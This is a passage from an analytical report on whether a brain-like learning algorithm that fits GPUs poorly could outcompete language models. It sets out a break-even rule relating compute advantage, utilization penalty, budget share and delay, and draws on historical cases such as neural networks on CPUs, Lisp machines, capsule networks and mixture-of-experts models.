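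Training environments, the simulated workplaces and graded problems that models practice on, may carry over better. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data and environments, and a challenger that learned by acting could practice in the same environments. Byrnes expects that the algorithm he has in mind won't depend on training data for its capabilities. If he is right, better data would lower the incumbent's costs without helping the challenger, so all of the incumbent's gains from data would count toward G.

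Kernels are mostly specific to one algorithm. FlashAttention can't speed up a learner that doesn't use attention, and fast code for routing tokens to experts can't speed up a network without experts. A challenger can still use the AI that writes kernels. It would also benefit from faster memory and better links between chips, whoever paid for their development.

The challenger could not use most improvements to the transformer itself, such as where to place its normalization steps and the rules for choosing the number of experts. It might be able to copy general ideas such as a better optimizer, but only if it also learned by gradient descent. In the September 2026 experiment, recipes improved 1.24-fold a year. A challenger that could use all the new data but none of the new recipes would therefore face a G of about 1.24 at that experiment's scale.

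### Whether the target is speeding up

All these estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research, which is no longer the case. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

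Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

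Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's capability depends on both its training computation and the efficiency of its software. If computation grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra progress, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires software efficiency to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that efficiency gains now arrive two to three times as fast as before. Because these gains multiply, doubling their pace squares the yearly factor G, and tripling it cubes G. A G of 3 would become 9 to 27, while a G of 1.3 would become only 1.7 to 2.2.

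Keeping up this pace will be difficult. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so their own output must increase by much more than the pace of progress does. In Cotra's simple model, the necessary increase was 4- to 9-fold when the acceleration began and is roughly 10-fold now, because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold increase. Kwa (2026) made a more cautious estimate in July, when Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Under standard economic assumptions, that implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

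It is also unclear whether AI helps with the improvements that matter most here. METR (2026) warned in July that agents may do well on textbook problems but fail to improve the highly optimized algorithms of leading companies. OpenAI measured the effect of coding agents on its own research in November, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the agents' performance as uneven. If the largest improvements can be confirmed only in large runs, faster researchers will still have to wait for those runs to finish. AI can more easily test improvements to data and training environments, which are also the gains a challenger has the best chance of borrowing.

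### A low and a high value for G

A reasonable low value is 1.3, assuming that the challenger can use the incumbent's data and training environments, that core algorithms keep improving at Byrnes's rate, and that AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A fair choice for the high value of G is 10. This is Ho's best guess for all software progress, and all of it counts if the challenger can borrow none of that progress. The older estimate of nearly threefold a year also gives almost 10 if AI has doubled the pace of software progress. G could be higher, particularly for capabilities that language models reached some years earlier, or if the acceleration at Anthropic continues and spreads to other companies.

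Over three years, the incumbent's FLOP requirement would fall by a factor of 2.2 at the low rate and 1,000 at the high rate. A challenger that starts with an A of 5,000 and does not improve would still have an advantage of about 2,300 at the low rate, but only 5 at the high rate.

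## How large an advantage must be to outweigh poor hardware fit

An advantage, A, of 5 would be plenty for a challenger that used GPUs as well as language models do, but far too small for one with a utilization penalty, P, of 100. The advantage needed also depends on how many chips the challenger's developers have and how long they take to perfect the algorithm. For a small laboratory, the budget and the delay can matter more than the penalty.

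### The break-even rule

To reach the same capability, the challenger's training run needs P/A times as much chip time (chips multiplied by hours) as the incumbent's. At the same price per chip, the challenger's run is therefore cheaper whenever A exceeds P.

Matching the incumbent's best model on a smaller budget requires a larger advantage. If the challenger's developers can afford only a fraction s of the incumbent's chip time, P/A cannot exceed s, so A must be at least P/s.

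The developers may also need τ (tau) years to perfect the algorithm. During that time the incumbent's FLOP requirement falls by a factor of G each year, so an advantage over today's language models shrinks by G^τ. The full rule is

A ≥ (P / s) × G^τ

Here A is the finished challenger's advantage over today's language models, and s is the challenger's share of chip time when its final run begins. If a laboratory buys no new chips, s falls every year because the leading companies keep buying them. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that training compute will grow about 3.5-fold a year and that better algorithms will contribute a further factor of 4.5 a year. If the incumbent improves at that pace, each year of delay would raise the laboratory's required A about 16-fold.

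### From ten to ten million

The table applies the rule with the low and high values of G from the previous section.

| Developer | P | s | Years of delay (τ) | Required A if G is 1.3 | Required A if G is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company that adopts the method at once | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Established company that adopts the method at once | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Established company that needs two years | 100 | 1 | 2 | 170 | 10,000 |
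| Laboratory with a tenth of the chips | 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 1,700 | 100,000 |
| Laboratory with a thousandth of the chips | 100 | 0.001 | 2 | 170,000 | 10 million |
| The same small laboratory with a perfect hardware fit | 1 | 0.001 | 2 | 1,700 | 100,000 |

In the ten-million case, the budget gap contributes a factor of 1,000, and the penalty and the delay contribute 100 each. Even with no penalty, the small laboratory would need an A of 100,000.

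Mid-range assumptions about the brain gave an A of 150 to 5,000. An established company that adopted the method at once could succeed with any value in that range, even at a P of 100, but the small laboratory could do so only if its P were far lower. Byrnes's lowest figures for the brain imply an A of 500,000 to 5 million, which would be enough for the small laboratory at the low G but not at the high one.

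The brain estimates are also slightly out of date. The estimate of 5,000 comes from a comparison with Grok 4, and language models have improved in the 17 months since its release. That improvement would lower the estimate to about 3,400 with the low value of G, or 190 with the high value.

### How small the budget share is

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a thousandth of its budget would be $50 million. Some challengers have much more than that. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion when he spoke to Patel in November 2025. If SSI spent all of it on chips in one year, s would be 0.06 and A would have to be about 1,700 to offset a P of 100.

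Sutskever argued that the gap is smaller than such totals suggest, because large companies use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever's argument is stronger for testing an idea than for matching the best model, where he agreed that much more compute helps.

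A laboratory can also raise its s by putting all its chips into one run. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small share of what OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spend on compute for research. If the leader's final run used a tenth of its chips, a laboratory with a thousandth as many chips as the leader could give its own run a hundredth as much chip time. Its required A would fall from 10 million to 1 million, but it would have no chips left for experiments during the run.

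Large companies could also copy the algorithm. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that companies with the most compute learn from those with less, as well as the reverse. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. At a G of 10, a large company that took seven months to copy an algorithm with a P of 100 would need an A of about 380. An algorithm could therefore be very useful to such a company without being enough for its inventors to catch up.

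### Falling short of the frontier

A challenger that misses the break-even point can still be useful. Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in compute efficiency to get "effective compute", as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. That formula counts FLOP but leaves out utilization. When it is included, the challenger's effective compute is s × A / P times the incumbent's.

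A small laboratory with an s of 0.001, an A of 5,000 and a P of 100 would have a twentieth of the leader's effective compute. If the leader's effective compute grows 16-fold a year, as Redwood Research estimated, the laboratory's model would match the best language models of 13 months earlier in capability.

We can roughly check this conversion against companies that already compete with less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. At 16-fold a year, a tenfold gap should produce a lag of about 10 months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, at four months, which corresponds to a gap of only 2.5-fold, so something else made up for a factor of about 4. A likely explanation is training on the outputs of leading models, which Epoch AI guesses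 in an earlier analysis narrows a tenfold gap several times over. The spending gap and the lag cover different groups of companies, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Epoch AI nonetheless concludes that greater efficiency probably can't fully make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it doesn't rule out that a large algorithmic breakthrough could. A challenger would be such a breakthrough, but if it couldn't learn from language-model outputs, it would lack the help that has kept the Chinese companies close.

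Sources disagree about how much a shortfall matters. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that another tenfold increase in training spending may raise a model's skill from an undergraduate's to a PhD's. But MIT Sloan describes a simulation comparing a model whose computing budget grew 3.6-fold a year with one that had a budget of $1,000. The gap between them widened for about five years and then narrowed, because additional compute brought diminishing returns.

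Amodei also says that many of the improvements AI companies find save a factor of about 1.2, some save about 2, and a very few save about 10. A challenger with a P of 10 would have to equal one of these rare large improvements just to break even. An A of 10 million would take seven of them if their savings multiplied perfectly, which they probably would not, judging by the combined changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

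### An advantage that grows with the run

So far we have treated A as fixed, but the transformer's saving over the LSTM grew with the size of the run. If a challenger's saving also grows with run size, we can estimate the size at which A would exceed P.

With C as the training compute in FLOP, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the removable part of the loss are 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the transformer and 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. Setting them equal gives the compute each design needs for the same loss. The ratio of the two amounts is the transformer's advantage:

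A ≈ 10^(−5.03) × C^0.388

where C is now the transformer's compute. Suppose that a challenger improved on language models in the same way but had a utilization penalty, which the transformer did not.

| Required A | Size of the challenger's run | Size of the incumbent's run at equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^15 FLOP | 3 × 10^16 FLOP |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^20 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
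| 100,000 | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 × 10^30 FLOP |

Such a method would overcome a penalty of 100 in a run of about 10^18 FLOP, which is tiny by today's standards. If the incumbent ran at 40 percent of peak, each of the two runs in that row would take just under four days on a single H100.

This is an extrapolation, especially for the LSTM, because the experiments only went up to about 10^18 FLOP. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, the challenger's run would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and if it were 25 percent larger, about 2 × 10^17. Forethought quotes slightly different gains from an earlier version of the experiments, 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. On a log-log plot, a line through those two points reaches 100-fold at about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. All of these runs are small enough for a university laboratory.

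In the last row, a laboratory with a thousandth of the chips and a P of 100 needs an A of 100,000 even without a delay. The formula gives an A that large when the incumbent's run is about 14,000 times the size of Grok 4's. At Grok 4's size, it gives an A of about 7,000, which would make the challenger 70 times cheaper for the company with the large fleet but leave the small laboratory short by a factor of 14.

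The example is also favorable, since the switch from LSTMs to transformers was the largest single improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. Most changes gave about the same advantage at every scale. A challenger whose advantage stayed sixfold would not overcome a hundredfold penalty, however large the run.

An advantage that grows with scale also changes the effect of delay. Forethought notes that an algorithm with a threefold gain today might have a hundredfold gain if someone discovered it later, when training runs are larger. On the LSTM-to-transformer curve, a fivefold yearly increase in the incumbent's compute would multiply A at the frontier by about 1.6 each year. That would more than offset a G of 1.3 but fall far short of offsetting a G of 10.

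### Capabilities the incumbent cannot reach

If no amount of compute would give a language model some ability, poor GPU utilization affects only how much the competing algorithm costs and when it is ready.

Suppose the challenger needs 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain performs in a billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. With a P of 100, the run would take about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million, and 10,000 GPUs would finish it in about 290 days if the algorithm could use them all at once. With a P of 10, it would cost $14 million and take the same GPUs 29 days. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 averages about $137 million a day, so even the higher price would hardly deter a large company. A laboratory that could spend $50 million a year would need nearly three years to pay for the run with a P of 100.

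The challenger's advantage could become very large even if the incumbent kept improving. If the incumbent's error on some task approached a floor as a power law in compute, with the transformer's exponent of 0.093, each halving of the remaining distance to the floor would take about 1,700 times as much compute. If the challenger had no such floor, its advantage would soon far exceed a hundredfold hardware penalty.

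Sutskever expects a limit of this general kind. The Decoder (2025) reports that he thinks scaling will keep improving the models but "something important" will still be missing. The most plausible candidate for what is missing is the ability to learn continuously on the job. But an apparent limit may apply only to one training recipe, not to the whole approach. Reinforcement learning gave language models large gains in mathematics and programming after years in which companies had mainly scaled pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Anyone who relies on a limit has to explain why adding another stage of training would not raise it.

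### Running costs after training

The break-even rule covers only training, and a model that is cheap to train may be expensive to run. Running the model has a separate compute advantage and utilization penalty. In the earlier comparison, the brain and GPT-3 used roughly the same amount of computation for a similar stretch of language. If a brain-like algorithm saved no computation when it ran, its running costs would rise by the full utilization penalty.

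Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Even if a challenger could do the same work with free training, Anthropic's total spending would rise if the challenger cost more than 2.5 times as much to run. A challenger with an A of 5,000 in training and a running penalty of 3 could therefore lose money for its owner.

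Running costs may also be taking up a larger share of budgets. The Epoch Brief reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Either companies gave agents a larger share of their chips or they learned to run each agent with less computing. In the second case, the challenger would face a G for running costs as well as for training.

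The penalty would be smaller if the developer froze the finished system's weights, because thousands of users could then share one copy. But the system could no longer learn on the job, and that ability may be the main reason to buy it.

Even if the algorithm ran slowly and each customer needed a separate copy that kept learning, it might be worth running in jobs that language models cannot do. If one copy occupied a whole H100 at $2 an hour and worked as well as an engineer, the employer would compare that price with the engineer's wage. Running costs rule out a slow algorithm mainly in jobs that a language model already does.

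### Hybrids and first customers

A developer could also combine the two approaches, for example by using a language model for general knowledge and a different algorithm for learning from experience. Amdahl's law gives the saving. If the challenger replaces a fraction f of the incumbent's chip time, total chip time falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f × P/A)

If the new algorithm takes over 80 percent of a language model's computation (f = 0.8) and its FLOP savings, A, are fifty times its hardware penalty, P, chip time falls 4.6-fold. Even an infinite A would cut chip time only 5-fold, because the remaining fifth of the computation would take as long as before. A hybrid also limits the damage from poor fit. If 1 percent of a model's computation moved to a learner that saved no FLOP and had a P of 100, total chip time would only double, which might be acceptable if the model gained a new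 ability.

Developers can also modify the challenger to lower P, giving up some of A in exchange. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), a paper about chips that compute with physical processes, argues that an algorithm should be judged by its best version for the hardware, since designers can often shift work from one part to another. For the private-weight learner described earlier, updating after every 64 experiences instead of every one would lower P on an H100 from 118 to 1.8. The change would be worthwhile as long as it reduced A by less than a factor of 64.

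A small laboratory could avoid the budget gap at first by choosing a narrow market. There it would compete with the cheapest language model that does the job, whose developer may have spent no more than the laboratory can, so s could be close to 1. But G is likely to be high for narrow tasks that leading models already perform, so the laboratory would have better prospects in work such as robotics, where language models lack examples. Revenue from such work would also help pay for more compute. Raising the compute budget from $50 million to $500 million a year cuts the A needed to match the leader by a factor of ten, if the leader's budget does not also grow.

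## Past cases in which hardware fit decided which method won

A method's advantage, A, and its utilization penalty, P, determine whether it is worth using, but researchers seldom know either in advance. They may drop a good method because the computers of their day run it slowly. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that this has happened repeatedly. Some ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, even if they are no better than their rivals, while good ideas that fit badly can look like failures for years. Charles Babbage, for example, designed a programmable computer in 1837 but had trouble making precise enough parts, and engineers rediscovered its main ideas a century later.

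Babbage's machine shows that hardware can delay a good idea for a very long time. Several cases from the history of AI include figures that bear on the narrower question of whether a 10-fold or 100-fold penalty would do the same to a learning algorithm.

### Neural networks before and after GPUs

By 1989 researchers were using backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, to train convolutional networks, which are suited to images. They ran these networks on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. A CPU does only a few calculations at a time, but a neural network requires millions of multiplications that could all happen at once.

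*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reports training times for networks of four sizes on a dual-core CPU and on Nvidia's GTX 280, a gaming GPU. The table gives the time for a million training examples.

| Connections in the network | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
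| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The speedup grew with network size largely because the CPU got slower. Each example takes about 10 FLOP per connection, so the CPU performed about 12 billion FLOP/s on the smallest network and 3.6 billion on the largest. The GPU's rate rose from 153 billion to 261 billion.

GPUs helped other methods much less. When Raina and colleagues gave each patch of an image its own private weights, the program had to multiply many small matrices instead of a few large ones, and the speedup was only about 10-fold. They also tested sparse coding, which describes an image using a few of 1,024 learned building blocks. The speedup was 15-fold when about 10 percent of the blocks were active, but only 5-fold when 3 percent were, because the extra sparsity sped up the CPU program far more than the GPU program. These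 speedups were 5 to 14 times smaller than the largest dense network's. A method that ran as fast as dense networks on CPUs could therefore be about 10 times slower than them on GPUs.

The GPU also made it practical to test an old method on large networks. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation to train plain networks with up to nine hidden layers. Earlier work had suggested that deep networks of this kind were no better than shallow ones, and the team found no published attempts to train very large ones on this task. Their best network misread 35 of 10,000 digits, while the best earlier method, which was more complicated, misread 39. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, which ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU. On a CPU, the same run would have taken about six months.

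In 2012 a convolutional network now known as AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. If CPUs were again 40 times slower, training on two CPUs would have taken about seven months.

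Google researchers trained a network with over a billion parameters on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, then trained networks of similar size in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Their first program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs capable of more than a trillion, because each neuron connected only to its own small region of the image. They changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared the same region, which turned the work into dense matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s. Developers of a more efficient algorithm that fits GPUs poorly might adapt it in a similar way.

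Poor hardware fit explains only part of the 23 years between 1989 and 2012. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, ordinary progress makes up for a 40-fold penalty in five to eight years. For much of the remaining time, no affordable chip would have given neural networks enough computing power.

Krizhevsky and colleagues blame the disappointing results of neural networks in the 1980s on a lack of labeled data as well as computation. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, while most earlier collections had only tens of thousands. It also used newer techniques, including a simpler formula for a neuron's output that, in one test, let a network reach the same training error six times as fast. Prejudice also held neural networks back. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional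 networks, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

The GPUs that ended the penalty were developed for the video-game market. Programming them for anything but graphics was awkward until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system similar to C. AlexNet won five years later, a much shorter time than the method had gone without hardware that was both available and easy to program.

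### Lisp machines

Rule-based AI lost even though it had computers designed for it. For decades, many AI researchers wrote programs, usually in the language Lisp, that manipulated symbols according to rules supplied by people. Lisp checks the type of each piece of data while a program runs and recycles memory automatically, both of which slowed down ordinary computers. In 1981 the company Symbolics began selling Lisp machines, whose processors did this work in hardware. Symbolics co-founder Russell Noftsker claimed, according to Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues in *Symbolics, Inc*, that passing a message between two parts of a program took 3.5 microseconds on a Symbolics machine and 1,000 on a traditional design. That is a nearly 300-fold difference, but the claim covers a single operation and comes from someone selling the machines.

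Ordinary computers caught up with Lisp machines within about six years. In December 1987 GigaMos Systems, another maker of Lisp machines, compiled *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a confidential comparison of running times. A theorem-proving test took 12 seconds on a Symbolics 3600, 6.6 seconds on a Sun 3/260 workstation and 3.4 seconds on the newer Sun 4/260. Better compilers, the programs that translate code into a processor's instructions, had removed much of Lisp's speed disadvantage. In *Lisp*, Gabriel (1991) reports that three Lisp programs on a Sun 3 in 1987 took between 0.90 and 1.07 times as long as the same programs in C. Gabriel worked for a company that sold Lisp software for ordinary computers, so he had a reason to choose favorable tests, but GigaMos had the opposite interest and its figures also favored ordinary computers.

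Symbolics machines were also more expensive, at $36,000 to $125,000 in 1988, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 and could do many other jobs. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. In *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, another co-founder, Dan Weinreb, explains that workstation makers could use Intel and Motorola processors, which kept getting cheaper, and that a small company could not keep up with them. But he also blames bad management, expensive leases and the collapse of interest in expert systems, the rule-based programs that many customers had bought the machines to run. Graylin and colleagues mostly blame the company's lack of clear goals.

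Software and faster mass-market chips removed Lisp's large hardware penalty without anyone designing a chip for the language, which is some encouragement for a challenger. But the mass-market processors of the 1980s were general-purpose, and each new generation ran almost every program faster. Much of the recent improvement in AI chips has been in matrix circuits, which would not help a learner with private weights.

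Rule-based AI failed to deliver what its promoters had promised, even though it had run on specialized hardware while neural networks struggled on CPUs. Computer Architecture Today describes the view that deep learning won on merit because it improved more than its rivals as computing power grew. The failure of rule-based AI supports this view, but it leaves the question open for methods that never ran fast enough for anyone to see how they would scale.

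### The transformer and recurrent networks

The transformer fit the hardware better than the recurrent networks it replaced, and it also needed fewer FLOP. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once, whereas a recurrent network such as an LSTM must process them one at a time.

Suppose a program trains on 128 texts of 1,000 tokens each. The recurrent network has to take 1,000 steps in order, and at each step the chip loads the weights to process only 128 tokens. By the roofline rule, this would still allow 43 percent of an H100's peak, so the main problem is the delays between so many small steps rather than memory. The transformer can process up to 128,000 tokens each time the chip loads the weights, and it needs far fewer sequential steps.

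When Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, their smaller version translated English into German better than Google's leading recurrent system, with about a seventh of the training computation. They estimated the computation from how long the chips ran and how fast each kind of chip could work. A program that left its chips half idle would therefore appear to use twice as many FLOP as it actually did, so the factor of 7 combines A with P.

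Gundlach and colleagues later counted FLOP directly, which excludes the effect of hardware utilization, and found that the transformer still needed far fewer than the LSTM. Hardware fit probably sped up the switch to transformers, but there is no good evidence that it made the worse method win. Still, the LSTM's slow training may be one reason researchers put so little work into scaling it.

Recurrent designs have since returned in versions that train in parallel, such as Mamba (2023). Their inventors removed most of the slowdown by changing the algorithm to suit existing chips.

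### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, and colleagues proposed capsule networks in 2017 as an improvement on convolutional networks. A capsule is a small group of neurons whose joint output describes a part of an object, including its position and angle. Each capsule sends its output mainly to the capsules in the next layer whose outputs match its predictions. The design should help a network recognize objects from unfamiliar angles and keep track of how their parts fit together. Early media reports called the design an "amazing breakthrough", according to *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?* (Noor, 2025).

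Barham and Isard (2019) report in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* that their calculations for capsules ran reasonably well on a CPU but badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Existing libraries had fast kernels for only a small set of standard operations. Compilers could generate new kernels, but when the two researchers tried this with an ordinary convolution, an hour's search could still produce a kernel that was 8 times too slow. The best available solution was to build the capsules out of standard operations, which copied and rearranged about 100 times as much data as necessary. If memory traffic limited the program's speed, this could make it up to 100 times slower than a well-written kernel.

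The hardware penalty for capsule networks is well documented, but their advantage over standard designs is not. In *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network*, Gu (2021) reaches the conclusion stated in the title and points out that few studies had compared the two designs thoroughly or shown which components of a capsule network were responsible for the reported gains. Capsule networks have not displaced the standard designs in the nine years since their introduction, but without a clear advantage they might have failed on any chip. Larger experiments might also have revealed an advantage. Barham and Isard argue more generally that slow software discourages researchers from trying unusual ideas at all.

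### Methods that spread despite poor fit

Mixture-of-experts models became common even though they break up the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. A single expert may receive too few tokens to keep the chip busy. Mixtures of experts date from 1991, and Google researchers applied them to very large networks in 2017.

Large batches solve most of this problem. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. In a batch of 16,000 tokens, each of the 256 experts receives 500 on average, well above the 295 that an H100 needs to run at full speed. In a batch of 2,000, each would receive about 63, which limits the chip to 21 percent of its peak. The method fits GPUs better in large training runs than in small ones.

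Traffic between chips was the other obstacle. Nvidia's engineers reduced it enough to reach 34 percent utilization, compared with 40 percent for an ordinary model, which gives a P of about 1.2. If the traffic had continued to take 60 percent of the training time, P would have been nearer 3. Estimates of A range from 2 to 20, so the method was attractive under most of them before the optimization and under all of them afterwards.

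Reinforcement learning has a less obvious problem because a model has to generate its attempts at a task before it can learn from them. A transformer generates text one token at a time, as a recurrent network does, and the chip has to load the model's active weights again for each new token. The chip can use each load for many answers, but every answer also needs its own record of the tokens so far. This record grows with the answer's length and, like private weights, can't be shared between answers.

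DeepSeek's published figures allow a comparison of training and generation on the same chip, Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed and memory bandwidth. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.66 million chip-hours and, as calculated earlier, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s, or 35 percent of its dense 16-bit peak. In early 2025, a server with eight of these chips handling customer requests generated about 14,800 tokens per second. At 74 billion FLOP per token, each chip performed about 137 trillion FLOP/s, or 14 percent of that peak. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic in both cases. Measuring against the 8-bit peak would halve both percentages but leave P for generation at about 2.5.

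A reinforcement-learning run usually generates text less efficiently than a busy service that runs a model for customers, because some answers are much longer than others and chips may sit idle until the last one is finished. But generation is only part of the computation, since producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and learning from it takes about 6.

| Utilization during generation | Utilization during learning | Utilization overall | P of the whole stage |
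|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 35% | 25% | 1.4 |
| 3% | 35% | 10% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 35% | 4% | 9.5 |

The 3 and 1 percent rows are hypothetical. They show that even very inefficient generation would give the whole stage a penalty of only about 10. The penalty rises if a program discards some of its attempts without learning from them, because generation then makes up more of the work.

The benefit easily justified such a penalty. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a competing one only four months later, without either company having to wait for a new kind of chip.

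Models that recommend videos and products have succeeded despite a larger penalty, 28 in the case described earlier. Companies still use them because they need to look up information about millions of separate users and items, and a penalty matters less when no dense network does the same job more cheaply.

These successes don't transfer directly to a brain-like algorithm. Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning both kept the transformer's dense matrices, so developers could reuse most of their existing kernels. Both methods also kept gradient descent and the same training data. Companies could add either one to a system that already worked and compare the results before committing.

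### What the record leaves out

We know that poor hardware delayed neural networks because they eventually succeeded. An equally good method that never got suitable hardware would be missing from the record or would look like capsule networks, with a documented hardware penalty but no proven advantage. Historians can't count such methods, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how often a hundredfold hardware penalty defeats a better method.

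The record is also selective in the other direction, because supporters of a failed idea may blame poor hardware rather than consider that the idea was wrong. A convincing case that hardware held a method back needs evidence that the method did better once it had suitable hardware. Such evidence exists for neural networks but so far not for capsule networks.

Nobody knew the advantages in advance, either. A researcher in 1995 could have measured how slowly a neural network ran on a CPU, but could not have calculated how well a network like AlexNet would do on a collection of photographs that didn't exist yet. The break-even rule would not have helped, because nobody could have given a value for A. Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning avoided this problem because their penalties were small enough for developers to test them and see the gains.

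At a P of about 10, developers have managed to use a method when its gain was visible, and they have often reduced the penalty by changing the algorithm. With P still near 100, no learning method in the record has displaced a rival that fit the hardware well. Neural networks came closest, but they won only after moving to different chips.

| Episode | Hardware penalty | Advantage | Delay and what ended it | What it implies for a P of 10 or 100 |
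|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks on CPUs | 13 to 73, compared with a GPU | Unknown until 2012, then 15.3% error against 26.2% | 23 years, of which a 40-fold penalty explains perhaps 5 to 8; gaming GPUs | At 10, small tests remain practical; near 100, large ones may have to wait for new chips |
| Lisp on ordinary computers | Nearly 300 for one operation, by the seller's account | No lasting advantage for rule-based AI | About 6 years; better compilers and faster CPUs | Even 100 can disappear, if mass-market chips improve at the work the method needs |
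| Recurrent networks against the transformer | Not measured separately from FLOP | The transformer also needed fewer FLOP | Recurrent designs returned once they could train in parallel | Little about either value, because the better-fitting method was also more efficient |
| Capsule networks | 8 in a compiler test; up to 100 from extra data movement | None established | No recovery after nine years | Either value can discourage the tests that would reveal an advantage |
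| Mixture-of-experts models | About 3 before optimization, 1.2 after | 2 to 20 | About seven years from large-scale tests to DeepSeek-V3; large batches and better software | Developers can probably overcome 10 if the gain is clear; no evidence about 100 |
| Reinforcement learning on language models | 1.4 to about 10 for the whole stage | Equivalent to about 10 times the pretraining compute | Months; no new chips needed | Developers will accept 10 for a large gain; no evidence about 100 |
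| Recommendation models | 28 in one measured case | No dense network does the job as cheaply | No clear delay | Companies will accept 10, and perhaps 100, if no rival can do the job |

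## How poor hardware fit slows the search for a new algorithm

Developers took up mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning because they could afford to test them and could see the gains. A new algorithm with a large utilization penalty, P, is harder to test because the penalty applies to every experiment, perhaps years before a final training run.

### What a penalty of 30 does to a small budget

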